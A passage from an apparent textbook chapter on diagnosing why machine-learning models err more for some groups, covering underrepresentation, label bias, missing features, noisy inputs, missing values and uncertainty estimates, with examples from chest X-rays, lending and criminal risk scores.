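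### Women in chest X-ray data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%, while keeping the number of images with each disease equal for men and women. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and measured AUROC separately for each sex.

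Networks trained on only one sex did worse on the other. When women made up 25% of the training data, average AUROC for women was significantly lower than with equal numbers, and the same was true for men when they were the minority. But increasing a sex's share from 50% to 100% did not significantly change the results for that sex. The pattern was the same in a second collection, CheXpert, and with two other network designs. Petersen and colleagues note that such networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, so they could probably have represented the best rule for each sex at once, but training mostly on one sex did not produce both rules.

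A shortage of women in the training data did not explain every gap. According to Petersen and colleagues, even networks trained only on women were less accurate for women than for men at detecting some diseases, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural thickening (a thickening of the lining around the lungs). The gap for these diseases was wider when the training data had equal numbers of men and women. No disease clearly showed the opposite pattern, in which networks trained only on men were less accurate for men.

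*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred and could dominate the results. On the NIH images, the networks still detected pneumothorax better in men, whatever the mix of men and women in the training data. On CheXpert, the pattern reversed. Removing the lower two-fifths of each image, to exclude the breasts, did not close the gap. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network had trained on.

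These results make it less likely that either a shortage of women or breast tissue is the main cause of the pneumothorax gap. The cause seems more likely to be something about the NIH images or labels. One possible cause is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to give a negative result for patients without a drain. A model that relies on drains will miss untreated cases, and it will miss more of them in whichever sex has fewer drains, a problem that counting the men and women in the training data would not reveal.

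More recent research is mixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better results for men than for women in three datasets, and better results for patients aged 40 to 64 than for younger or older ones. It concludes that performance closely follows each group's share of the training data. But the study did not vary any group's share, so the worse results for older patients could come from having too few of them in the data or from their X-rays being harder to read.

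*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, of 117 chest X-ray classifiers that used features from nine ready-made image models. AUROC differed significantly between men and women in 8 of the 54 classifiers for one X-ray collection, and in none for the other collections. No classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUROC at the two hospitals that recorded race. With the same threshold for every group, however, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 additional false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease.

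The same pattern appeared in 299 other classifiers, some of which used image models trained on racially balanced data. Balancing the image models' training data did not remove the difference in false positives, but the experiment doesn't show what balancing the final classifier's data would have done. One hospital had only about 500 Black patients in its test data, so the analysis could have missed small differences in AUROC there.

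An investigator should therefore draw learning curves for AUROC or squared error as well as for error rates at the threshold. If the groups differ only in their error rates at the threshold, more data of the same kind may not close the gap, because even perfectly calibrated scores can produce one when risk is distributed differently across the groups.

### Removing people and changing their labels

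In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of too few examples and wrong labels, using five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In some experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others, they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered and repeated each experiment ten times.

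The table shows the percentage-point gap in true positive rates for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes from the first column.

| Data and comparison | Original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21* | 21* |
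| Adult income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29* | 43* |
| COMPAS reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| Census employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German credit, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| NIH chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6* | 9* |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16* |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group did not significantly change any of the eight gaps, but changing 20% of its positive labels significantly widened four. Label errors generally widened the gaps most when other features revealed group membership. In the employment data, where few features did, wrong labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups and the gap hardly changed.

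Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the research literature overemphasises underrepresentation. Their evidence is persuasive for tabular data and simple models, but the two changes they compare aren't equivalent. Turning positive labels into negative ones directly teaches a model to mark fewer members of the group positive, which tends to lower the group's true positive rate, while removing people at random has no such direct effect.

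The datasets also differ greatly in size. The Adult data include more than 10,000 women, so removing 80% still leaves about 2,000, before setting some aside for testing. That is probably enough for a logistic regression with about a hundred features, so the learning curve was already nearly flat over the range the experiment tested. The same cut could reduce accuracy much more for a group that started with 200 people.

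Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, gives a different result for the medical images. In the original skin data, it was 1 point higher for patients with darker skin than for the others. It was 4 points lower for them after 80% of them were removed, and 1 point lower after the label changes. On the chest X-rays, each treatment moved the gap between groups by 2 points. By this measure, scarcity harmed the image classifiers at least as much as moderate label bias did, so the main result shouldn't be extended to them. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. When carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups are scarce, they recommend giving testing priority over training.

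### Data from new sources

Rolf and colleagues describe an early example of targeted collection in face recognition. After the Gender Shades study, companies collected more data for the groups on which their systems had performed poorly. This reduced errors for those groups and often raised overall accuracy. The companies may have changed their models at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show how much the new images contributed. Outsiders can rarely find out, because a learning-curve test requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model. For the British police system, the test would probably need the vendor's cooperation.

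A learning curve predicts the benefit of more examples like the existing ones, but additional data often come from another hospital, camera or country. In the recovery example, having only 25 patients from B added 4 to the group's squared error. Suppose the hospital adds 75 patients from B who were treated at another hospital, which keeps everyone 4 days longer. The combined estimate is then 3 days too high, which adds 3² = 9, and the remaining uncertainty adds 100/100 = 1. B's additional error rises from 4 to 10, although the group has four times as many examples. If the other hospital kept patients only 2 days longer, the additional error would be 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, which is less than the original 4, so the new data would help.

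Alloula and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues (2024) and Hulkund and colleagues (2025) in which training on a suitable subset of the data gave better results in a particular setting than training on all of it. They also cite medical imaging studies in which increasing the share of women in the training data did not improve results for women and sometimes made them worse.

Poor labels can have the same effect. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of a group's positive labels, then compared training with and without that group. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for unmarried people in the income data. Leaving them out reduced the gap by 13 points with the changed labels, but it also reduced the gap by 7 points with the original labels.

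Before paying for a large collection, the investigator can obtain a few hundred examples from the new source, add them to the training data and retrain the model. The test data should come only from the population the model will be used on. If the group's error rises, or falls much less than expected from its learning curve, the new examples probably differ from the old ones in their labels, their measurements or the kind of people they describe.

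## Testing whether the model lacks features it needs

More examples cannot lower a group's error below the level that the existing features allow. If a group's learning curve flattens at a high error, the model may lack a feature it needs for that group. The same features can be informative for one group and weak for another. Twenty years of repayment records help a lender predict whether a 50-year-old will repay a loan, but a recent immigrant has no such records.

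Suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will repay, and all of them look the same on the recorded features. In group A, everyone has a 0.9 probability of repaying. In group B, the probability is 0.9 for people with a steady income and 0.3 for people with an irregular one. Half of B has each type of income, but the lender doesn't record which type an applicant has. The lender's best estimate for everyone in B is therefore the average probability, 0.6.

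| | Group A | Group B, income pattern unrecorded | Group B, income pattern recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of repaying | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 |
| Best achievable error | 0.10 | 0.40 | (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20 |
| Approved at a cut-off of 0.7 | Everyone | Nobody | Half |
| Approved at a cut-off of 0.5 | Everyone | Everyone | Half |

Recording the income pattern halves B's error. It leaves A's error unchanged because the pattern makes no difference to repayment in A. The remaining gap of 0.10 comes from people with irregular incomes, whose repayment is still hard to predict. The effect on lending depends on the cut-off. A cautious lender would start approving half of B, while a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would start rejecting half of B.

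### Statistical discrimination

Economists have studied this problem, which they call statistical discrimination, since the 1970s. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described an employer who can't observe applicants' ability and relies on a test. If the test is less reliable for one group, even an employer with no prejudice will give that group's scores less weight.

Suppose two groups have the same average ability, 50, and the same variance, 100, but the test's noise variance is 25 for A and 100 for B. The best weight on the score is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, as for the two blood tests in the section on measurement. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 in A and 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 in B. An applicant who scores 30 gets 34 in A and 40 in B, so the test's lower reliability for B hurts its high scorers and helps its low scorers. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977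 that these effects cancel in a group's average pay, unless employers also dislike uncertainty.

They don't cancel when the employer has a fixed bar. If ability and noise follow normal distributions and the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 62, 9% of A and 4.5% of B get jobs. With a bar of 38, 91% of A and 95.5% of B get jobs. Weak features therefore tend to reduce a group's share of scarce opportunities, but can increase its share of common ones.

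### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this kind of difference in the US mortgage market, using credit reports on 50 million people. They compared applicants' credit scores with later defaults. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers counted an applicant as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. By this measure, the scores' AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

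Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 credit-report variables for about 365,000 applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally changed the gap between the groups much, so the model was not the main reason for it.

The contents of the files mattered much more. The score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The researchers sorted files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage, then calculated what the gap would be if the score were equally accurate for both groups within each type. For minority applicants, the gap would still be 0.025, about half of the actual 0.054. The share was also about half for low-income applicants.

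The rest of the gap arose mostly among people with no past defaults. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to foresee. The study did not measure income shocks directly, so this is a plausible guess, and another unrecorded feature might explain the gap instead.

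They also modeled how lenders decide, to estimate the effect of the noise. Banks approve more mortgages shortly before an examination of their lending in poorer areas, and this provided the information the model required about applicants close to the approval line. In the model, the random error in the scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the disparity in approval rates by about half.

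That estimate assumes normal distributions and leaves out interest rates. It is also hypothetical, because nobody has found data that would make the scores equally precise, and no credit file could make them so if unstable incomes cause part of the problem. The estimate is better as evidence that noise matters than as a forecast of what new data would achieve. Thin files can also stay thin, because people who can't borrow don't build up the records that would help them borrow later.

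### Adding cash-flow data

In lending, the obvious candidate for a missing feature is the money flowing through an applicant's bank account. Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested it in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US research organisation FinRegLab. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the work. Zhao and Cochran trained models on credit-bureau data with and without bank-account data, then checked the predictions against defaults on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The table gives the AUROC for each group.

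| Model and data | Black and Hispanic | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit data | 0.8459 | 0.8704 | 0.0245 |
| Logistic regression, credit and cash-flow data | 0.8482 | 0.8740 | 0.0258 |
| Machine learning, credit data | 0.8709 | 0.8851 | 0.0142 |
| Machine learning, credit and cash-flow data | 0.8744 | 0.8863 | 0.0119 |

Cash-flow data improved predictions slightly for both groups but narrowed the gap only in the machine-learning model. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning narrowed the gap far more. This differs from what Blattner and Nelson found and is a reason to try a more flexible model before paying for new features.

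Adding cash-flow data to the machine-learning model improved its predictions but did not increase approvals for every group. At a cut-off of 3% predicted risk, the approval rate for low-income consumers fell from 43.0% to 42.0%, and the rate for low-income consumers who defaulted fell from 5.9% to 5.4%. The approval rate for higher-income consumers rose from 72.3% to 73.1%.

The study could not test cash-flow data on the people for whom it should matter most. Only about 2,000 consumers in the data had no credit score, and about 3,000 had a score but no more than two accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these groups too small for reliable results. Everyone in the sample had also opened an account, so the results may not apply to people whom lenders usually reject.

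Evidence from small-business lending is more encouraging, and suggests that new features help most when the existing ones contain little information about the applicant. Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs*, report that personal credit scores are noisier and too low for younger business owners, because a long credit history raises the score. According to NBER's *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit*, approval rates ranged from about 19% for the youngest owners to 26% for the oldest. Because some applications went to several lenders, Hair and colleagues could compare lenders' decisions on the same applicant. Lenders that used recent cash flows were more likely to approve younger owners, and the effect was concentrated among the youngest owners and those with low credit scores. FinRegLab's *Sharpening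 the Focus* (2025) found a similar pattern in about 38,000 small-business loans, where prediction improved most clearly for early-stage firms and owners short of money.

### Estimating irreducible error

A learning curve that levels off at a high error may mean a feature is missing, but a model that is too rigid for the group produces the same curve. Repeating the curve with more flexible models helps distinguish these causes. If the models' errors all level off at about the same value, a missing or noisy feature becomes the more likely explanation. In the lending example, every model's error for B would level off at 0.40.

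Statisticians have also tried to estimate irreducible error directly. The best-known method predicts each person's outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar person in the data, their nearest neighbour. If two people have identical features and the same probability p of a positive outcome, their outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The best possible model errs with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. With unlimited data, the copying rule's error rate R therefore gives bounds on both sides:

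(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ irreducible error ≤ R

For group A in the lending example, R is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the irreducible error lies between 0.10 and 0.18. For group B, R is 0.48, so the irreducible error lies between 0.40 and 0.48. Once the lender records the income pattern, B's R falls to 0.30 and the bounds fall to 0.18 and 0.30, a range that contains the true value of 0.20.

Chen and colleagues applied a version with five neighbours to the Adult income data. It estimated the irreducible error at 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict from the recorded features. They also tried a method based on how much the features of high and low earners overlap, which gave 0.001 to 0.040 for men and 0.001 to 0.027 for women. The two methods' intervals don't overlap for either sex, so at least one method must be wrong.

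Men are harder to predict under both methods. That ranking is more believable than the numbers themselves, but it doesn't show that the features are worse for men. Outside managerial jobs, 26% of the men and 9% of the women earned more than $50,000, so a model that used no features and predicted a low income for everyone would have those same error rates.

No method of estimating the irreducible error is guaranteed to approach the right answer as data accumulate unless the investigator assumes something about the data. Chen and colleagues cite Antos and colleagues (1999) for this result. Suppose repayment depended entirely on whether an applicant's income in dollars was even. The irreducible error would be zero, but applicants with incomes of $41,302 and $41,303 would look almost identical and have opposite outcomes. In a sample with few exact matches, the nearest-neighbour method would estimate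 the irreducible error at about 50%. The method works only if people with similar features have similar risks, and "similar" depends on how the investigator scales and combines the features.

This is a particular problem when comparing groups of different sizes, because people in a small group have more distant neighbours. Their outcomes differ from their neighbours' outcomes more often, so a shortage of examples can look like a missing feature. Using the same number of people from each group reduces the problem, and repeating the estimate at several sample sizes shows whether it is still falling as the sample grows. The safest upper bound on irreducible error, apart from sampling error, is the test error of the best model anyone has built, but there is no equally safe lower bound.

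### Looking for clusters with unexplained error

An estimate of irreducible error doesn't show which feature is missing. Chen and colleagues recommend dividing people into clusters and looking for those where the error gap between groups is unusually large. In the income data, they split people on one feature at a time. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the false negative rate was 0.412 for women and 0.157 for men. In all other occupations the rates were much closer, at 0.543 and 0.461.

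Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers, and that more detailed job categories might help. This is reasonable, since someone who runs a small shop and someone who runs a bank may both count as managers. But as with any gap measured at a threshold, the investigator should check whether the gap remains in squared error or AUROC.

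For the intensive care patients, they used a topic model to find sets of words that tend to appear together in the doctors' and nurses' notes. Some topics corresponded to diseases. Error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups among cancer patients, and from 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients. Some of that variation may be due to chance. Only about 570 of the patients were Asian, for example, and only some of them had cancer.

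The investigator then shows the cases in the cluster to an expert. An oncologist might notice that the notes seldom include the stage of the cancer, or that they include it less often for patients previously treated at another hospital. The expert's suggestion is a hypothesis that the investigator still has to test.

### Recording a candidate feature for a small sample

The most direct test is a pilot study. The investigator records the candidate feature for a random sample from each group and measures how much it improves predictions for each group. A small sample can be enough if the new model has only two inputs, the existing model's score and the new feature, instead of hundreds. The investigator can add an interaction between the new feature and group membership if the feature may matter more in one group.

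A small pilot is enough to detect a strong feature. In the lending example, a pilot with 200 people from B would compare repayment rates of about 90% and 30% in two sets of 100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.055, so a true difference of 60 points would be unmistakable. If the rates were 65% and 55%, the standard error would be 0.069, and a pilot of this size would probably miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 750 people. Because both rates are above 0.5, this weaker feature also wouldn't change any decision at a cut-off of 0.5, which is another reason to measure squared error as well as the number of mistakes.

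The pilot has to record the feature's value at the time the model would have made its prediction. If staff ask borrowers about their income after some have defaulted, the answers may reflect the default. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people who agree to share their bank statements may have more orderly finances than people who refuse. A lender can check this by comparing the existing model's error for people who agreed and people who refused.

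### Values missing more often in one group

A database may include the needed feature but have more missing values for one group, as with thin credit files. The remedy is then to complete that group's records, which may be much cheaper than adding a new feature for everyone.

Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, give several reasons why some groups have more missing data than others. People may withhold information that others could use against them, staff may delete sensitive details, and organisations may collect data about minorities less thoroughly. In the Adult dataset, about 6% of people have no recorded occupation and 2% have no recorded country of birth.

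The right treatment depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish these cases:

- Values are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to anything, as when a clerk accidentally skips a line.
- They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded information, for example if older people answer fewer questions and the data include age.
- They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the unrecorded values themselves, as when people with low incomes leave the income question blank.

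A statistical test can rule out the first case, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did so for the Adult, COMPAS and Titanic datasets. No test can distinguish between the other two without the missing values.

Many fairness software libraries delete incomplete rows. This shrinks the training data most for the group with the most missing values. In the three datasets, the groups' rates of favourable outcomes were usually closer in the incomplete rows than in the rest, so deleting those rows can make the training data more unequal. A lender also can't delete an applicant who leaves a question blank, because that person still needs a decision.

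The alternative is imputation, which fills each gap with a substitute such as the average, the most common value or a prediction from the other features. In the lending example, suppose the income pattern is missing at random for 40 of every 100 people in B, and the software fills in "steady" for all of them. The data now list 70 people with steady incomes, 30 recorded and 40 filled in. Of these, 51 will repay (27 of the 30 and 24 of the 40), so the model gives all 70 a score of 0.73. A lender with a cut-off of 0.8 will reject the 30 people whose true probability of repaying is 0.9, while one with a cut-off of 0.7 will approve the 40 whose income pattern is unknown and whose average probability is only 0.6.

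Adding a flag that marks imputed values solves this problem, because the model can then give the three sets of people scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. But the flag leaves B's error at 0.28, compared with 0.20 if every record were complete. Imputation calculates a substitute from the data available, so it can't recover the missing information. The flag is also risky if people can choose to leave a question blank. Applicants with irregular incomes would get 0.3 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a blank one, and once they learned this, the flag would no longer mean what it did in training.

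To test whether missing values explain B's higher error rate, the investigator can delete values from A's records at the same rate and in the same pattern as in B's, then retrain and test the model. If A's error rate rises to about B's level, missing values could explain the difference. If A's error rate barely changes, missing values probably don't explain the difference, unless the feature matters more in B or B's values are missing for reasons the experiment did not copy.

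### When an extra feature makes decisions worse

Everything above assumes that the recorded target is a sound measure of the intended one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that when it isn't, adding a feature can improve predictions of the recorded target but worsen predictions of the intended one.

The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests when a court cares about offences. Suppose an offence leads to an arrest half the time in heavily policed areas and a quarter of the time elsewhere. Two people each had two arrests last year. Suppose also that people offended 4 times on average last year, and that those who offended more tend to move halfway back to that average.

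| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses the area as a feature will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and a court that treats arrests as a measure of offending will wrongly conclude that this person is more dangerous. Without the area, the model makes the same prediction for both people, which is less accurate for arrests but misleads the court less.

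The proof rests on a simple identity for squared error against the intended target:

change in error from adding a feature = added spread − 2 × covariance with the truth

The added spread is how much the feature makes predictions vary among people who are alike on every other feature. The covariance measures whether those variations follow the true outcome. If the recorded target is correct, the covariance equals the added spread and the error falls. If the covariance is less than half of the added spread, the error rises. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also proves that extra features still help in general when the recorded target differs from the truth only by independent noise.

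The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. They had to simulate offending because nobody records it. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, including a feature for whether an arrest took place in such an area made predictions of offending worse. The feature improved predictions when they instead assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. It's impossible to tell from the data alone which assumption is right.

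Their second test used the synthetic version of the hospital records from the health cost study. They trained two models to predict future medical costs, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs, race, sex and age. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. Because they removed 22 features at once, the test doesn't show which of them made the larger model's selections worse.

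This seems to conflict with the study of colorectal cancer by Zink and colleagues, in which including race improved predictions for Black patients. The difference is probably due to the target. A cancer diagnosis is a fairly good record of having cancer, so race helped the model predict the disease. When the target is cost, race and past spending help the model predict who will get less care.

A pilot should judge a candidate feature against the intended target whenever possible. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends obtaining the true outcome for a subset of people, which can help even if the subset is too small to train a model. For example, a hospital could give a few hundred patients a thorough medical examination and compare how well models with and without the new feature predict the results.

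## Separating the causes when several are present

A deployed model often has several of these problems at once, and most tests are affected by more than one of them. More examples, better inputs and a new feature might each narrow the same gap. The investigator therefore has to work out which combination of causes would produce the results of several tests.

### What each cause does to each test

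Petersen and colleagues published a table that matches causes to diagnostic methods. In simplified form, it reads:

| Cause | Effect | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or noisy labels, or unrepresentative selection | Statistical bias and misleading test results | Consult experts, compare labels with other outcomes, collect better labels |
| The best prediction for the same features differs between groups | Statistical bias | Balance the groups or train separate models |
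| The model is too rigid, and the groups' features differ | Statistical bias | Balance the groups or make the model more flexible |
| Too few examples for a flexible model | Variance | Draw learning curves, estimate uncertainty from lack of data |
| A harder prediction task | Irreducible error | Draw learning curves, estimate inherent uncertainty |

Balancing the groups can help both when the model is too rigid and when the best prediction for people with the same features depends on their group, so an improvement doesn't show which cause is present. Making the model more flexible without adding group membership as a feature should help if the model was too rigid. It won't help much if the best prediction depends on group, unless other features reveal the group.

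The last row combines missing features and noisy inputs, which need different remedies. Petersen and colleagues warn that none of these methods comes with a guarantee and that their list of causes is incomplete.

The next table shows how to separate these causes using the tests from the previous sections. Each entry describes what usually happens to a group B's measured error when only that cause is present and the developer retrains the model where necessary.

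| Cause | Learning curve as B's data grow | Separate model for B | More accurate inputs | Expert relabelling of test cases | Pilot of a new feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Still falling | Often rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Shared model fits B badly | Falls if B's share grows | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Missing feature | Flat at a high error | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
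| Noisy inputs | Flat at a high error | May fall slightly | Falls | Little change | Falls if the feature overlaps with the noisy one |
| Offset in B's inputs | Falls if B's share grows | Falls | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Random label errors | Flat at a high error | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Wrong target, or label errors in one direction | Any pattern | May seem to fall | Any pattern | Changes, and may rise | May seem to fall |

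The learning curve and the separate model are the easiest tests to run because they need only existing data. But they give nearly the same results for a missing feature, noisy inputs and random label errors. They also can't distinguish an offset in B's inputs from a shared model that fits B badly for some other reason. To separate these causes, the investigator has to collect new data, such as paired readings, expert labels or a candidate feature.

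### Causes that produce the same data

Missing features and noisy inputs can produce identical records. Suppose two hospitals use a blood test to predict an outcome, and measure both as differences from their averages. In the first hospital, the outcome equals the true blood level, which has a variance of 100, and the test adds noise with a variance of 25. In the second, the test is exact and its readings have a variance of 125. The outcome there is 0.8 times the reading plus an unrecorded feature's effect, which has a variance of 20.

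In both hospitals, the readings have a variance of 125, the outcomes have a variance of 100, and the covariance between them is 100. If everything follows a normal distribution, no analysis of the records can distinguish the hospitals. The best model in each predicts 0.8 times the reading and has a mean squared error of 20. A perfect instrument would reduce that error to zero in the first hospital but leave it at 20 in the second. Petersen and colleagues add that what looks like noisier input in one group may be due to an unobserved cause that matters more in that group.

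Label errors are harder to separate out because they can look like any of the other causes or hide them. Random errors raise the level at which a learning curve flattens, as a missing feature does. They also slow learning, so the curve may still be falling, as it would be if the group had too few examples.

Label errors in one direction can make a shared model look unsuitable. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, two patients had the same 50% risk, but the chance of a recorded diagnosis was 45% for the patient in group A and 30% for the patient in group B. If the groups are the same size, a shared model predicts 37.5% for both patients. Separate models predict 45% and 30%, which reduces the measured squared error by 0.0056 in each group. The investigator would count this as an improvement, although the prediction for B has moved further from the true 50%.

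The same errors also make B look easier to predict. At a true risk of 50%, the irreducible squared error is 0.25 in both groups, but measured against the recorded diagnoses it is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 in A and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 in B. If B's patients also lacked an important feature, this larger reduction in B could offset part of the error gap that the missing feature creates.

### Estimates of "lack of data" and "inherent" uncertainty

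Petersen and colleagues recommend, among other methods, estimating two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the task. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may guess 20% from very little data. If software could measure the two separately for each group, the results might show whether to collect more examples or new features.

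A common method trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting values. Each network predicts an average outcome and a variance for every patient. The method then calculates

total uncertainty = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted averages

and treats the first term as inherent uncertainty and the other as lack of knowledge. If three networks predict 8, 10 and 12 days in hospital, each with a variance of 100, the inherent part is 100 and the part from lack of knowledge is 2.7.

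Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such estimates are fundamentally incomplete. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree with each other, so the estimated lack of knowledge is low. The method also counts the shared mistake as noise in the outcome, which inflates the estimate of inherent uncertainty. They showed this on synthetic data with a region where the outcome had almost no noise but was hard to learn. In that region, the networks overestimated inherent uncertainty and underestimated lack of knowledge.

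This failure matters for groups because a shared model that suits the majority can make the same mistake about a minority every time. In the earlier hospital example, a rigid model predicted 3 days too few for everyone in B, and recovery times had a variance of 100. Networks with that flaw could estimate an inherent variance of 109 for B and almost no uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The hospital might then search for new features when it needed a model that could adjust for B.

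Jiménez and colleagues also object that networks trained on the same data can't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with 200 networks trained on 20 different samples. The ensemble captured only the variation due to random training choices, so it understated the effect of limited data. They recommend treating these estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for systematic errors separately.

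Later research supports much of this criticism. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the features of 13 real datasets and generated outcomes by known rules, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. They tested 17 methods, and the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the inherent part, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part, which comes from lack of knowledge. Most methods missed the models' systematic errors. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), earlier studies also found that epistemic estimates can pick up disagreement between human labellers, and can shrink as a model grows even when training data are scarce.

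*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which estimates of the two kinds had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on a standard image collection, which suggests that they measure nearly the same thing. Other results are more favourable to these methods. Wizgall and colleagues found that the true quantities were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average by one definition, and that many methods added little further correlation. They tested only predictions of continuous outcomes, so classifiers may behave differently. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that these estimates generally miss systematic error, but argues that they can be trustworthy locally if the model meets a calibration condition.

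Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty may help a hospital decide which patients a doctor should review, but they are too unreliable to divide a gap between groups into its causes. Learning curves and pilots test the effects of data and features more directly.

### The Data Bias Profile

Several tools are designed to trace a gap in error rates to its sources. Ceccon and colleagues, whose experiments with removing people and altering labels were covered in an earlier section, propose one called the Data Bias Profile. It has three measures and does not require clean data.

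- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Proxy strength is the AUROC of a classifier that predicts group membership from the other features.
- Separation difference measures how much better a model ranks positive cases above negative ones when the positive cases come from the advantaged group. It averages two differences, one for comparisons within each group and one for comparisons between groups.

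When the researchers altered their datasets, each measure changed mainly with the problem it was meant to detect, although the separation difference barely changed with label errors in the COMPAS data. The profile also helped predict whether a repair would work. In the Adult data, proxy strength for marital status was 0.99, and removing the feature most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the disparities. In the census employment data, proxy strength for race was only 0.68, and removing the feature most closely related to race had almost no effect.

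A high separation difference can occur without label bias. In the earlier example with two risk levels, the labels were correct and the scores were perfectly calibrated, but 28% of group A and 44% of group B were positive. Suppose a positive outcome is desirable and A is the disadvantaged group. The AUROC is 0.69 within B and 0.66 within A, a difference of 0.04 when calculated from the unrounded values. Counting ties as half, a random positive case from B outranks a random negative case from A 85% of the time, while a random positive case from A outranks a random negative case from B only 50% of the time, a difference of 0.35. The separation difference is therefore about 0.19.

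A missing feature or a noisy input can also make one group's cases harder to separate. Ceccon and colleagues accept that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from data that accurately record a difference between groups, and they give no thresholds for what counts as too much. The profile is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for diagnosing one.

### Dividing a gap between inputs and outcomes

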